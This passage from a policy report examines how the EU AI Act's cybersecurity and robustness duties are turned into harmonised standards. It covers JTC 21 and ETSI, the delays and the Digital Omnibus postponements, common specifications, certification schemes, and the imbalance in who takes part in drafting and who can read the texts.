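But JTC 21 can't give EN 304 223 legal effect just by referring to it. Under the request, a clause that only points to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirement, so the committee would have to write ETSI's provisions into its own text. The cybersecurity draft has no normative references (outside documents that a user must apply), so a provider could follow it without reading EN 304 223.

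ETSI could influence what the duty means more indirectly, through the Cyber Resilience Act. If it writes a harmonised standard for that law, a provider could use the standard to show that its software meets the law's security requirements. Meeting those requirements can also count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15. So ETSI may have more legal influence on the ordinary security of AI products than on how providers defend against the attacks its AI group has studied since 2019.

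### Missed deadlines and new dates

CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The Commission adopted a new request on 23 June 2025 and gave them only ten weeks, until 31 August. EN 18286 missed that deadline by more than ten months, and the cybersecurity standard will miss it by more than 16 months even if it appears on schedule. The deadline was never realistic, since the Commission itself called the subject complex and new.

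In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, which lets them skip the final vote on a delayed AI standard if its public enquiry is positive. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 would then deal with the comments in the next version. So if a hospital engineer points out during the enquiry that a test is too easy, the first version may still contain that test.

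The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It cites delays in preparing the standards and appointing national authorities as reasons.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
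| Listed sensitive use | Ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, or the product itself | X-ray classifier | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, a company that sells hiring software will have about seven and a half months to apply it.

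Systems already on the market get further relief. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring program before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling it to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage security work, because a company that retrains its model to resist a new attack might worry that the change is significant enough to bring the whole program under the Act. The Commission could remove the doubt by explaining which security updates count as significant.

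### Common specifications and certificates

If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act, including the conditions for doing this in Article 41. The Commission must have requested a standard and, for instance, not received it by the deadline. It must also not expect to be able to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

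The case for common specifications is stronger for robustness than for cybersecurity, where a standard may be only weeks away. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. A provider that chooses not to follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they put more pressure on companies than a voluntary standard does. As legislation, they would also be free to read. But the Commission would need enough specialists to write them and keep up with new attacks.

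Providers could also use an EU cybersecurity certificate, which gives a presumption of conformity with whatever part of Article 15's cybersecurity duty it covers. A certificate could be stronger evidence than a provider's own declaration if the scheme required independent testers to attack the system. *Mind the gap in standardisation of cybersecurity for artificial intelligence* reports that ENISA was considering in 2023 whether an EU scheme for AI was needed, but none appears to have followed.

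The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would require ENISA to maintain schemes as well as prepare them, and would normally allow 12 months to develop one. Parliament's vote is planned for March 2027, so a scheme requested under the new rules would come too late for the December 2027 date. Its drafters would also still need to decide how strong the test attacks should be.

### Who should write the standards?

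The argument for leaving this work to standards committees is that people who build AI systems know which tests are feasible. A rule written without them might require a proof of robustness that nobody can produce for a large model. Such expertise is scarce, and StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* appealed for specialists to join JTC 21's work on these two subjects, which both later fell behind.

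Companies can pay their specialists to attend standards meetings, and other organisations often can't. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including the French company Mistral, and found that large companies had more influence on the standards because they had more resources. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that around 200 people registered for a four-day JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen that November. For a charity with one AI specialist, a meeting that long takes about a fifth of that person's working month. Like companies, trade unions and charities can contribute to the drafts but have no vote on adoption.

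The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that standards bodies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to protect fundamental rights. It also asked how the Commission would check that they served the public interest. The current request requires CEN and CENELEC to report on the participation of small companies and civil society, and to gather expertise on fundamental rights. These reports can show that a group is missing, but they don't give it influence. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process.

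Efforts to speed up the work have made the problem worse. CEN and CENELEC gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group of writers, and several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. But delay also harms the public, because without a standard each provider decides privately how much resistance to attack is appropriate, and applicants and patients have no say.

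Both sides have a point because the standards mix technical questions with questions about acceptable harm. Engineers are best placed to decide how to generate altered X-rays for a test, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrong diagnoses an attacker may cause before the classifier fails the test. A committee with far more manufacturers than patients will probably choose a limit that manufacturers can meet.

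Outsiders also have trouble getting access to the texts. DIN sells the cybersecurity draft from €149.80. That is a small expense for a manufacturer, but a patients' group that wanted drafts in all ten areas might have to spend €1,500. ETSI lets anyone download EN 304 223 for free. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledges in its request that people may ask for access to the AI standards on this basis. The ruling mainly helps people read finished standards, when it is too late to comment on the drafts.
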